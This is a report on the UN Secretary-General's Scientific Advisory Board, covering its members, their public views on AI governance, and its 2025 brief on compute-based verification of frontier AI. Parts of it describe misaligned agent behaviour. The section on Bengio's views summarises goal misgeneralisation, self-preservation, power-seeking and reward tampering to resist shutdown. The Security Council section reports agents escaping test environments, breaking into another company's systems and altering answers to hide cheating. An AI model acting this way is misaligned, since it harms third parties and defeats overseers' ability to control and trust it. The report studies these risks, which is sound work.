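# The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board: its members, its AI experts and its AI briefs

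## What the Board is and who sits on it

The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board (the Board) is a group of scientists and UN officials who advise the head of the United Nations on new developments in science and technology. António Guterres, Secretary-General since 2017, announced it on 3 August 2023. Its members from outside the UN include Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li, two of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI).

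Much of the Board's public work consists of science briefs, short papers on single scientific subjects that it writes for the Secretary-General and then publishes. The Board's *Publications* page lists 11 briefs, on subjects from deep-sea mining to neurotechnology, and two are about AI. The first AI brief, dated 13 June 2025, covers verification, meaning ways for one party to confirm another's claims about how it develops or uses AI. The second, dated 19 March 2026, covers AI deception, in which an AI system gives people or other systems a false picture of its knowledge, intentions or abilities.

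The 2025 brief focuses on frontier AI. CADE's summary of the brief, *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines this as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced systems of the day, so the models that qualify change with each new generation. Training and running them takes a great deal of computing power, known as compute.

### Why Guterres set it up

Guterres had promised such a board in *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 plan for the UN's future. He argued in the launch press release, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board for Independent Advice* (2023), that scientific progress was raising "ethical, legal and political concerns that require multilateral solutions".

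The *Project Document* (2025) of the Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme, which pays for the Board's staff and research, gives a more practical reason. UN agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) employ excellent scientists, but those scientists had weak links to the UN's top leadership and little regular contact with one another.

Ban Ki-moon, Guterres's predecessor, also had a scientific advisory board, with 26 members. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, ran its secretariat from Paris. In the programme's view, that cut the board off from daily decisions in New York, and it reached UN leaders only through an annual report and one retreat a year. Guterres put the new board's secretariat in the Secretary-General's own Executive Office, inside the team that supports senior decisions. The plan was for about five people, split between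 the Executive Office and the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research arm, with a total budget of $2.14 million for three and a half years.

The Board's main audience is the Secretary-General and the senior management team. The programme also hopes to reach Resident Coordinators, who head UN teams in individual countries. Under its terms of reference (United Nations, 2025), the Board alerts UN leaders to breakthroughs, briefs them on the risks and benefits, and advises on subjects that the UN system does not yet cover. Its role is only advisory, so it cannot regulate AI or anything else, and governments and companies do not have to act on what it writes.

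Two other UN bodies are easy to confuse with the Board. The High-level Advisory Body on AI (2023–24) had 39 members from government, business, academia and civil society, and drew up recommendations on governing AI internationally. IISD reported at the body's launch that it was to consult the Board during its work. One of its recommendations led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the AI Panel), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Minkara notes that the AI Panel will publish a yearly scientific assessment covering only AI.

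Bengio belongs to both the Board and the AI Panel. He co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, as Guterres mentioned in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A statement Bengio makes as co-chair therefore does not indicate what the Board thinks.

### External members, UN-system members and the network

The Board has two kinds of member. External members are scholars from outside the UN, whom the Board's papers call "independent scientists". UN-system members are the chief scientists and other senior officials of seven UN bodies. All members serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. They may talk to the media, but they speak for the Board only when it asks them to. They must declare conflicts of interest and keep the Board's discussions and papers confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn who argued for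 what.

Around the members stands a network of 11 scientific organisations, the network institutions:

- the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA)
- the Global Young Academy (GYA)
- the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP)
- the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP)
- the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA)
- the International Science Council (ISC)
- the Organization for Women in Science for the Developing World (OWSD)
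- Southern Voice
- the Social Science Research Council (SSRC)
- The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS)
- the World Federation of Science Journalists (WFSJ)

These organisations nominate experts, comment on drafts and help with the Board's yearly survey of coming developments. At least one, the SSRC, joined at the invitation of the Secretary-General's office. The SSRC lists the first areas of focus as AI, climate change and biotechnology. The terms of reference are unclear about whether these organisations are part of the Board or only associated with it, and the official headcounts exclude them.

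### The members

The table starts from the 14 people listed in a February 2025 leaflet by the UN Scientific Advisory Board and adds later changes. For UN officials, it gives the field of their post and the country where their organisation has its headquarters.

| Member | Field | Institution | Country of work | AI expertise | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **External members** | | | | | |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer science | Université de Montréal; Mila – Quebec AI Institute | Canada | AI researcher | Founding member |
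| Asha de Vos | Ocean science | Oceanswell | Sri Lanka | – | Joined between August 2023 and February 2025 |
| Sandra Díaz | Ecology | Universidad Nacional de Córdoba | Argentina | – | Founding member |
| Fei-Fei Li | Computer science | Stanford University | United States | AI researcher | Founding member |
| Alan Lightman | Physics and humanities | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | United States | – | Founding member |
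| Thuli Madonsela | Law | Stellenbosch University | South Africa | – | Founding member |
| Thomas Südhof | Neuroscience | Stanford University | United States | – | Founding member |
| Anima Anandkumar | Computing and mathematics | California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | United States | AI researcher | Joined after February 2025 |
| Abdoulaye Djimdé | Malaria genomics | Parasites & Microbes Research & Training Center | Mali | – | Appointment reported March 2026 |
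| **UN-system members** | | | | | |
| Ko Barrett | Weather and climate | World Meteorological Organization (WMO) | Switzerland | – | Véronique Bouchet now has the seat |
| Lidia Brito | Natural sciences | UNESCO | France | – | |
| Beth Crawford | Food and agriculture | Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Italy | – | |
| Jeremy Farrar | Health | WHO | Switzerland | – | |
| Amandeep Gill | Technology policy | Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology | United States | AI policy | Founding member |
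| Andrea Hinwood | Environment | UNEP | Kenya | – | UNEP named a new chief scientist in 2026 |
| Tshilidzi Marwala | Engineering | UNU | Japan | AI engineer | Founding member |

Six of the seven founding external members, named in the list that accompanied UNU's *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board*, were still on the Board in February 2025. The seventh, Saleemul Huq, directed a climate research centre in Bangladesh and died in October 2023. De Vos is the only new external member in the 2025 list and presumably filled Huq's place, although neither list connects the two.

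The Board's UN seats belong to organisations, so the people holding them can change. WMO has had three people in its seat. Jürg Luterbacher joined in 2023 as director of its science and innovation department, according to the University of Giessen (2023). Barrett, WMO's deputy secretary-general, came next, followed by Bouchet, who now runs Luterbacher's old department. UNEP's seat has probably passed from Hinwood to Åsa Persson. This is an inference from Persson's appointment as UNEP's chief scientist, the post that carries the seat. Persson was due to start on 12 October 2026, according to the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change's *Åsa Persson steps down from the European Scientific Advisory Board*.

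Two external members, Anandkumar and Djimdé, have joined since the 2025 list. Anandkumar develops AI methods for science, including weather forecasting. Caltech's *Anima Anandkumar Appointed to UN Scientific Advisory Board* announced the appointment but is undated, so Anandkumar may have joined before or after the Board finished its March 2026 brief on AI deception. Djimdé is a Malian specialist in drug-resistant malaria. HEJNU's *African Scientific Leadership Gains Global Voice* (2026) reported Djimdé's appointment on 11 March 2026, and Djimdé's own research network, WANECAM, confirmed it in *An African Voice at the Heart of Global Scientific Decisions*.

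With seven earlier external members, two newer ones and seven UN seats, the Board should have 16 members, but Caltech gave the figure as 15. The Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) also gives 15, with eight external experts and seven from the UN, though another passage still has 14. That report covers 2025, so it may count Anandkumar and leave out Djimdé. Alternatively, a member may have left. New India Abroad's *Anima Anandkumar joins UN advisory board* named six of the seven earlier external members as Anandkumar's colleagues and omitted Madonsela, but this is weak evidence of a departure, since news reports often give partial lists.

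The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Board Members* page doesn't settle the question either. It lists Bouchet in place of Barrett and gives Bengio a new title at Mila, so someone has updated it since February 2025. It includes all seven older external members, Madonsela among them, but omits Anandkumar, Djimdé and most of the UN officials. This evidence suggests that the Board has grown by one or two people, without a wider renewal.

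Bengio was still a member on 19 May 2026, when the Board's new podcast introduced him as one in UN Interviews' *What happens when AI learns to lie?* (2026). The evidence that Li is still a member is slightly weaker. The members page and New India Abroad's list of Anandkumar's colleagues both include Li, and neither suggests that Li has left.

### How balanced it is

In February 2025, two of the seven external members, Bengio and Li, were AI researchers. That is a large share for a board that covers all of science, but a natural one because AI was among its three starting subjects. On the UN side, TWAS describes Marwala as an artificial intelligence engineer, and Gill's job was technology policy, so four of the 14 people on the board had some professional connection to AI. Anandkumar, whose views on AI differ from Bengio's, brings the number of external AI researchers to three. In the Caltech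 interview, Anandkumar complained of "fearmongering" about AI and wanted regulation to leave room for open-source work.

Three of the seven external members in 2025 worked at US institutions, two of them at Stanford. Another three worked in Argentina, South Africa and Sri Lanka, and Bengio worked in Canada. None worked in China or Europe, and neither do the two newcomers, who work in California and Mali. Four of the UN-system members have their headquarters in Europe, but they are there as international officials. For the AI briefs, the absence of an external member working in China matters most, because the Board warned in 2025 that frontier AI could lead to an "AI arms race" and China is one of the two countries most likely to take part in one.

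The Board says its network supplies the breadth. In its February 2025 leaflet, it promises "diverse representation through its global network institutions", and its terms of reference give particular weight to developing countries. The network does add some breadth, because TWAS, OWSD and Southern Voice exist largely to represent researchers from poorer countries, which a board of seven or nine scholars could not do by itself.

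According to the leaflet, the network represents more than 100,000 working scientists, while the MPTF Office, which administers the programme's money, puts the figure at over 200,000. Both figures count the members of large organisations, and few of those people ever advise the Board. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's yearly survey, *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), gathered the views of 192 scientists and technologists.

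A brief depends on the experts the network nominates. In November 2024 the ISC asked for nominations of experts on five subjects, one of them AI verification, and SCOR's *ISC Call For Experts & Resources* (2024) passed the call on to ocean scientists. The GYA nominated Maral Dadvar, who works in Frankfurt, for the Board's discussion of AI verification, according to Global Young Academy's *GYA Alumni Maral Dadvar contributed to UN Policy Paper*, so the network did bring in someone from Europe. But the secretariat said in the Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2025) that assembling "inclusive and diverse" groups of experts was one of its main difficulties, and it repeated the point a year later. Its remedy was to work with the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, and McMaster University in Canada to get reviews of evidence from scientists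 in developing countries.

### Appointments, and what happens after Guterres

The Secretary-General appoints the Board, but the terms of reference don't specify how external members are chosen or how long they serve. Nobody outside the UN can tell why Bengio and Li got seats and other AI researchers did not. The document is specific only about the two co-chairs, who come from among the members, serve for one year and can stand again. By contrast, members of Ban's board had two-year terms, according to Global Memo's *UN Scientific Advisory Board Named*. Members of the AI Panel serve three years, and three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 places, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*.

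Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the UN has published no plan for the Board beyond that date. Its terms of reference don't set an end date or require the next Secretary-General to keep it. Precedent suggests the Board may end with Guterres's term, since Ban's board ran from 2014 to 2016 and Ban left office at the end of 2016.

The programme that supports the Board runs for longer, to 31 December 2027, a year into the next Secretary-General's term. But by the end of 2025, only about $1.09 million of its $2.14 million budget had reached the UN bodies that carry it out. Its main donors were an Italian foundation, Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo, and Quebec's public research fund. The Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme again listed sustainable funding among its problems.

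At a debate in Geneva on 9 June 2026, Robbert Dijkgraaf, the incoming president of the ISC, asked the candidates to succeed Guterres how they would make science's role at the UN "stronger, more structural, in particular more equitable", as reported by Chikumbi (2026) in *The next U.N. leader may need to be a science diplomat*. He was asking about science at the UN generally, and a new Secretary-General could strengthen its role with or without this Board.

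## What the members with AI expertise have argued

The Board's discussions are confidential, so the public arguments of its four AI specialists in early 2025 (Bengio, Li, Gill and Marwala) are the best guide to what they may have argued there. Of the four, Bengio has written the most about the dangers of advanced AI and has asked governments to do the most.

### Bengio's case against AI agents

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of his current views. It distinguishes intelligence from agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. AI companies are trying to build agents that plan and act for themselves across almost any task a person can do. The paper argues that great intelligence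 becomes dangerous when combined with that kind of agency.

They argue first that it is difficult to give an agent the right goal, because nobody can write down in advance everything that people would find unacceptable. An agent may therefore obey the letter of an instruction but defeat its purpose, as people do when they exploit loopholes in the law. Even if the goal is perfectly worded, an AI may learn a different one that happens to produce good behaviour during training and safety tests, and then behave differently once people start to use it.

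Bengio and colleagues expect capable agents to try to preserve themselves and seek power even if no one asks them to, because an agent will usually do better at whatever goal it has by staying switched on and gaining resources. Their most extreme case is reward tampering. Developers train many systems with a numerical reward for good results, and an agent that took control of the reward could grant itself the maximum indefinitely. It would then have a strong reason to stop anyone from turning it off. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that reward tampering would be the best strategy for an agent capable of it, and one developer's report of a model that tried to tamper with its reward and failed.

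They say the likelihood of catastrophe is unknown and the possible harm extreme, so they apply the precautionary principle, as scientists have done with research that makes viruses more dangerous. They also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superhuman AI above 10%. Such surveys are weak evidence about something that has never happened, so the case depends mostly on the reasoning about goals.

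### "Scientist AI" and LawZero

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without acting in it. It would combine a world model that generates theories to account for the data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Every answer would come with a probability. The system would have a mathematical training target with a single best solution, rather than a goal to pursue in the world. More compute should bring it closer to that solution, making it both safer and more accurate. They contrast this with current models, which some experiments suggest become more prone to deception with more compute.

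A forecasting system can still influence the world, for instance if its prediction about an election changes how people vote. To prevent this, the paper proposes having the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect.

They see three uses for the Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments, and AI researchers could use it to work on more powerful systems without relying on agents. It could also serve as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and would block it if that probability exceeded a limit people had set.

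The guardrail is the most practical of these ideas because it does not require companies to give up agents, which they show no sign of doing. But the paper is a research plan, and it leaves open a problem with how people might use the system. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, take that action and ask again. The person and the machine would then together form an agent, even if the machine had no goals of its own.

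Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, in June 2025 to build such systems. LawZero describes its aim as AI that is "safe-by-design". It says a later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total it had raised to more than $35 million. Bengio therefore has a professional stake in one solution to the problem he describes.

### The International AI Safety Report and the AI Panel

Bengio has also led two large reviews of the evidence, neither of which recommends policy. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio chaired its second edition, which came out in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. It covers misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society.

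At a public session on 20 February 2026, which Digital Watch transcribed in *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), Bengio said such reviews should give governments with different interests a shared account of the facts, including where scientists disagree. He added that policymakers need to pay attention to an unproven risk if the harm could be catastrophic, and compared AI with climate tipping points, where past evidence is also too thin for certainty. This is a milder form of the 2025 paper's precautionary argument. It also shows that a review that makes no recommendations can still reflect a view about which risks deserve attention.

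The AI Panel works in a similar way. Its members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs on 3 March 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. When the Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, a reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized", which would damage its ability to provide evidence.

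Bengio summarized the findings in a United Nations statement on the report, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He was describing a lack of assurance, which is much easier to defend than a forecast of disaster.

### What Bengio asked of the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Bengio made a long list of recommendations to the UN Security Council, twelve weeks after declining to recommend anything for the Panel. France had called the meeting, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI platform Hugging Face also spoke.

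It followed several incidents over the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environments where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during similar tests.

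Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, said the agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human" and had altered their answers to hide their cheating. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He then asked for the following:

- Developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it, and again before they deploy it.
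- Governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and require liability insurance.
- Developers should monitor and report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism.
- International agreements should guarantee technical solutions that make AI safe by design.

The demand for proof before training is the most far-reaching, because it could stop a company from building a model at all. Other requests had wider support. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for rapid incident reporting, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the United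 States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance. Without the United States, an agreement would not cover the companies whose agents Bengio was describing.

The summer's incidents gave Bengio much better evidence than he had in early 2025 that agents will break rules to complete a task. They are weaker evidence of an irreversible loss of control. Bengio himself says the agents were trying to cheat on assigned tasks, and Hugging Face reconstructed what they had done.

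Bengio's tone also varied with the setting. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that two days before the speech, at an event with other members of the AI Panel, he distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" and called for "a global rational discussion". At the Council he called the dangers "real and imminent", though he also said that the future was uncertain and debated. News reports introduced him there as the Panel's co-chair, but the text of the speech mentions neither the Panel nor the Board, so its demands are best read as his own.

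### The dispute over conflicts of interest

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published by the British outlet Byline Times on 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported that the AI Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The accusation in the headline and summary is against the Panel as a whole and does not name Bengio.

LawZero is one possible connection between Bengio and the two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its early donors included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. It is a guess that Byline Times had these donors in mind. Their donations don't show that Bengio favours the companies, since he has asked governments to put both under a licensing regime they don't face now.

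The Panel had a disclosure rule before the Byline report. According to the United Nations, members must declare financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Kahl (2026) adds in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a personal newsletter, that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, such as withdrawing from a decision.

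The public can't check any of this. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues pointed out in July 2026, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, that the report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named the Panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues said this was "not evidence of capture" and asked for a standing committee on conflicts of interest. Part of the problem dates from the Panel's creation, when governments could not agree on detailed principles for it and the founding resolution left open how it would set its rules of procedure (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). At the UN-backed panels on climate and biodiversity, such rules cover conflicts of interest.

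Tucker and colleagues also asked why the report gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the everyday harms of existing systems. They wrote that those priorities "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They named nobody and did not question anyone's integrity, but the description fits Bengio. The same could happen on the Board, because an expert can shape a group's priorities just by knowing one subject very well. A declaration of interests would not reveal that influence.

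Kahl is concerned about the number of roles Bengio holds at once. Bengio sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research-funding programme that awarded LawZero a grant of up to £697,756. The British government says the advisory board has no part in choosing who gets grants. When asked in the House of Lords which interests the board's members had declared, the government didn't answer that part of the question. Kahl asks only whether anyone checks how Bengio's roles interact, and makes no allegation against him.

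When Britain appointed Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, it cited among his credentials his membership of a UN advisory board, very probably the Scientific Advisory Board. His seat on the Board may therefore have added to his influence elsewhere.

### Li: "science, not science fiction"

Li created ImageNet, the collection of labelled images that helped set off the current wave of AI, and co-founded Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. She took the opposite side from Bengio in her best-known policy intervention.

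In August 2024 Li wrote in *Fortune* against SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. The bill would have required developers of these models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down, and it would have made them legally liable in some cases. Li objected that developers can't foresee everything other people will do with a model. She also feared that the shutdown requirement would deter programmers from building on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and that universities and small companies would suffer most because they rely on such models. She added that the bill did nothing about existing harms such as bias and deepfakes.

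Bengio disagreed with Li in the same magazine that month and defended the bill as a measured first step. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked Li and other experts for advice on what to do instead.

Li also had a commercial interest in AI policy, as the head of the start-up World Labs. One of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, had campaigned against the bill. But her objections about open models and universities were consistent with her long-standing campaign for public computing resources for researchers.

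Li summarized her approach to AI policy in the *Financial Times* in February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. She wrote that policy should rest on "science, not science fiction", meaning evidence about what AI can do now rather than visions of utopia or apocalypse. She also wanted policy to be pragmatic and to support the whole field, including open-source developers and universities. In a November 2025 essay on AI that understands physical space, she again rejected both extremes and stressed that people build, use and govern AI.

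*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, makes the contrast between Li and Bengio less clear. Li led it with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outside experts be free to test models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that governments collect reports of AI incidents. They took no position on particular bills. They did not limit policy to harms that had already occurred, noting that people could predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. They also wrote that if the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, the consequences of doing nothing would be very serious. Bengio was among the experts who reviewed the draft.

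Li also addressed the Security Council, on 19 December 2024, at a meeting where Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke too. As in her other work, she focused on public investment in AI research, cooperation between countries and policy that follows the evidence. Her speech centred on strengthening those outside the AI companies, whereas Bengio's 2026 speech centred on restraining the companies. Some of the difference is due to timing, because Li spoke 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

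### Gill and Marwala on who gets left out

Gill is a former Indian diplomat who chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons before becoming the Secretary-General's technology envoy. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a 2019 essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, he asked whether AI would produce a few dominant powers, as nuclear weapons had. He saw a role for international forums that could include companies as well as states, since so much of the technology is privately owned.

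In office, Gill has focused on countries that have little say in governing AI. His office supported the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which found that 118 countries had joined none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Gill has cited this gap in arguing for a larger UN role and for help with computing power, data and training. His official position makes it hard to separate his own opinions from UN policy. It is also unclear whether he said "We cannot govern what we do not understand" at the February 2026 session, because Digital Watch attributes the line to him in its summary but to the host, Anil Ananthaswamy, in its transcript.

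Gill also coordinates the AI Panel's secretariat. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work, but Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation because Gill's office has its own policy mandate. Bengio co-chairs the Panel, so two of the Board's four AI specialists hold important positions connected to it.

In 2023 Marwala, an engineer who has written many books on AI, published a policy brief on synthetic data with two UNU colleagues, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs and Serge Stinckwich. Synthetic data are generated by computers to stand in for real records. They can help where real data are scarce or private, as is often the case in poorer countries, but they can reproduce errors and bias. The brief recommended that developers disclose when they use synthetic data and where it comes from, and that countries agree on quality standards. A companion brief called for safe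 ways to share data across borders, so that AI would not reflect only the places with the most data.

In a 2024 article for UNU, *Never Assume That the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Information Equals the Truth*, Marwala warned that a model can score well on accuracy and still mislead people, for instance if its data are biased or out of date. In that article he was concerned with flawed information and people's trust in it, while Bengio was concerned with systems that hide what they are doing.

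### Where the four agree and where they differ

All four want governments to have evidence that does not come only from AI companies, and they want companies to disclose more. Bengio's speech and Li's California report both call for incident reporting and for outside experts to examine models, even though the two disagreed over SB 1047.

All four want AI to serve more than a few companies and countries, but they differ on what that means. Li wants universities and small developers to have the computing power and open models they need for research. Gill and Marwala want poorer countries to have the skills and data to build and govern AI themselves. Bengio talks mainly about giving more people a say in decisions.

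The members disagree most sharply over what to do about a catastrophe that may never happen. Bengio thinks its severity justifies action before there is proof, and would make developers show that a model is safe before they train it. Li accepts that governments can prepare for harms they have not yet seen, but her recommendations rely on disclosure and outside testing, and would let companies keep building models in the meantime. Gill and Marwala have given catastrophic risk less attention than exclusion and poor data, and neither has campaigned for limits on training like those Bengio wants.

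## How a brief is made, and the 2025 brief on verifying frontier AI

The Board's members choose the subjects of its briefs on the advice of the Secretary-General. According to the Board, its members and the network institutions comment first, and then scientists from around the world contribute. For several briefs, research units in Brazil, Colombia and Uganda have also summarized the published evidence as part of a pilot project.

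After the ISC's November 2024 call for experts, the Board held a roundtable on AI verification. The Global Young Academy reports that participants could send short written statements beforehand. Its nominee, Dadvar, wrote about how to stop AI from widening inequality. At the roundtable, the experts broadly agreed that verification should let independent parties assess AI developers' claims. They debated whether governments could govern AI through compute, and many wanted the UN to be a neutral place to coordinate verification.

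In an endnote to the brief, the Board thanks 15 roundtable participants. The best known is Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, but several others specialize in verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) singles out three major works in the field, whose lead authors, Mauricio Baker, Benjamin Harack and Aaron Scher, all attended. The Board therefore heard from the people who knew verification best, but they also had professional reasons to think it worth pursuing.

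The researchers David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann reviewed the brief. Dalrymple had also attended the roundtable, so the review was not entirely independent of it.

The Board published the resulting brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, in June 2025. A disclaimer describes it as the Board's independent assessment, which the UN and scientists in general may not share. The endnote attributes the views only to the Board's external members, who include Bengio and Li but not Gill or Marwala.

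Nobody signed the brief as its drafter, and the UN University's page for it, *Verification of Frontier AI Models*, lists no author. Outsiders can't tell whether a member, the secretariat or someone else wrote it, or whether any external member disagreed with parts of it.

### What states would check

The brief has four pages of argument and two of references. The Board begins by arguing that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, which could lead to an arms race. It fears that they will put AI into military systems faster, ignore long-standing international norms and confront one another more directly. If states could confirm what each other's AI developers were doing, they would have less reason to assume the worst. The Board also thinks verification could make it easier to share AI technology around the world.

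Researchers can't yet do this by looking inside a model, because interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, was too weak in 2025 to prove anything to a suspicious outsider. The Board therefore looks mainly at facts about how a developer builds and runs a model. It thinks some of these can be verified now or soon, including how much compute the developer uses, where the chips are, where the training data came from and whether it carried out the safety tests it promised.

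The Board suggests four ways of checking:

- **Audits.** An outside institution inspects the developer, which requires access and some trust.
- **Software.** The developer keeps records that are difficult to falsify, possibly using cryptography.
- **Hardware.** Equipment in the data centre, or the chips themselves, attests to what the developer has done.
- **Whistleblower protections.** Employees can report safely on whether their employer's claims are true.

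It adds that a company's own reports can't replace outside checks. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain. It found that all three still relied on companies' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them.

The Board also lists military use among the things states might verify, and it is probably the hardest of them. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. They are more hopeful about data centres, where they think verification is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

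### Why the Board relies on compute

Most of the brief is about compute, for five reasons:

- **It is necessary.** Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and the amount had roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- **It is detectable.** Large-scale AI development needs big data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.
- **It is excludable.** Anyone can copy an algorithm, but a government can stop someone from getting chips. The Board notes that this makes compute politically contested, since some countries already restrict chip exports.
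- **It is quantifiable.** Inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between machines.
- **It is concentrated.** Few companies have enough compute to build frontier AI, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The Board compares compute providers, such as cloud companies, to airlines that check passenger lists and banks that check customers' identities. Airlines and banks already act as gatekeepers for governments, and the brief's main proposal would give cloud companies a similar role.

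### How the reporting scheme would work

Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the Board's example threshold of 10^26. Before training, the developer would notify its government or a designated international body. It would then ask a cloud company for chips, and the company would confirm that the developer had given notice before granting access. A developer planning a run below the threshold would not have to notify anyone.

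Governments could build on this by licensing developers and allowing only certified developers from participating countries to use large amounts of compute. That would give other countries an economic reason to join.

A cloud company would find it hard to overlook a run of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to complete the run.

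But a developer could split the work among several cloud companies, and Ansari notes that each company's records don't show a customer's total use across providers. The Board points out that developers can also rent data centres in other countries. The brief doesn't explain what would happen when a company trains a model in its own data centre. The company would then be both developer and compute provider, so the check would amount to another self-report.

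The Board calls the scheme technically feasible and leaves the political problems for others to assess.

### Most Claude models would fall below the threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the Board's example threshold, Anthropic could have trained those models without notifying anyone.

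Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that algorithms are improving rapidly, which lets developers get more from the same compute. This weakens the Board's first argument, because a fixed number of operations no longer separates frontier models from the rest. Frontier AI still needs a lot of compute, though, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

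Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. That supports the Board's wider case for verification, because outsiders who used such estimates to check whether a model had crossed the threshold would often have been wrong.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that, because the disclosure said "most", Anthropic's strongest models, such as Claude Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in those models, the threshold could still cover them. Nesov also estimated that newer training methods deliver about three times as much from the same compute, so the threshold might not cover them for long.

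The Board gave 10^26 operations only as an example, in an endnote, and governments could choose a lower number. The example is lenient compared with some other thresholds. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several proposals for international agreements, three of which would start licensing or monitoring at between 10^22 and 10^25.

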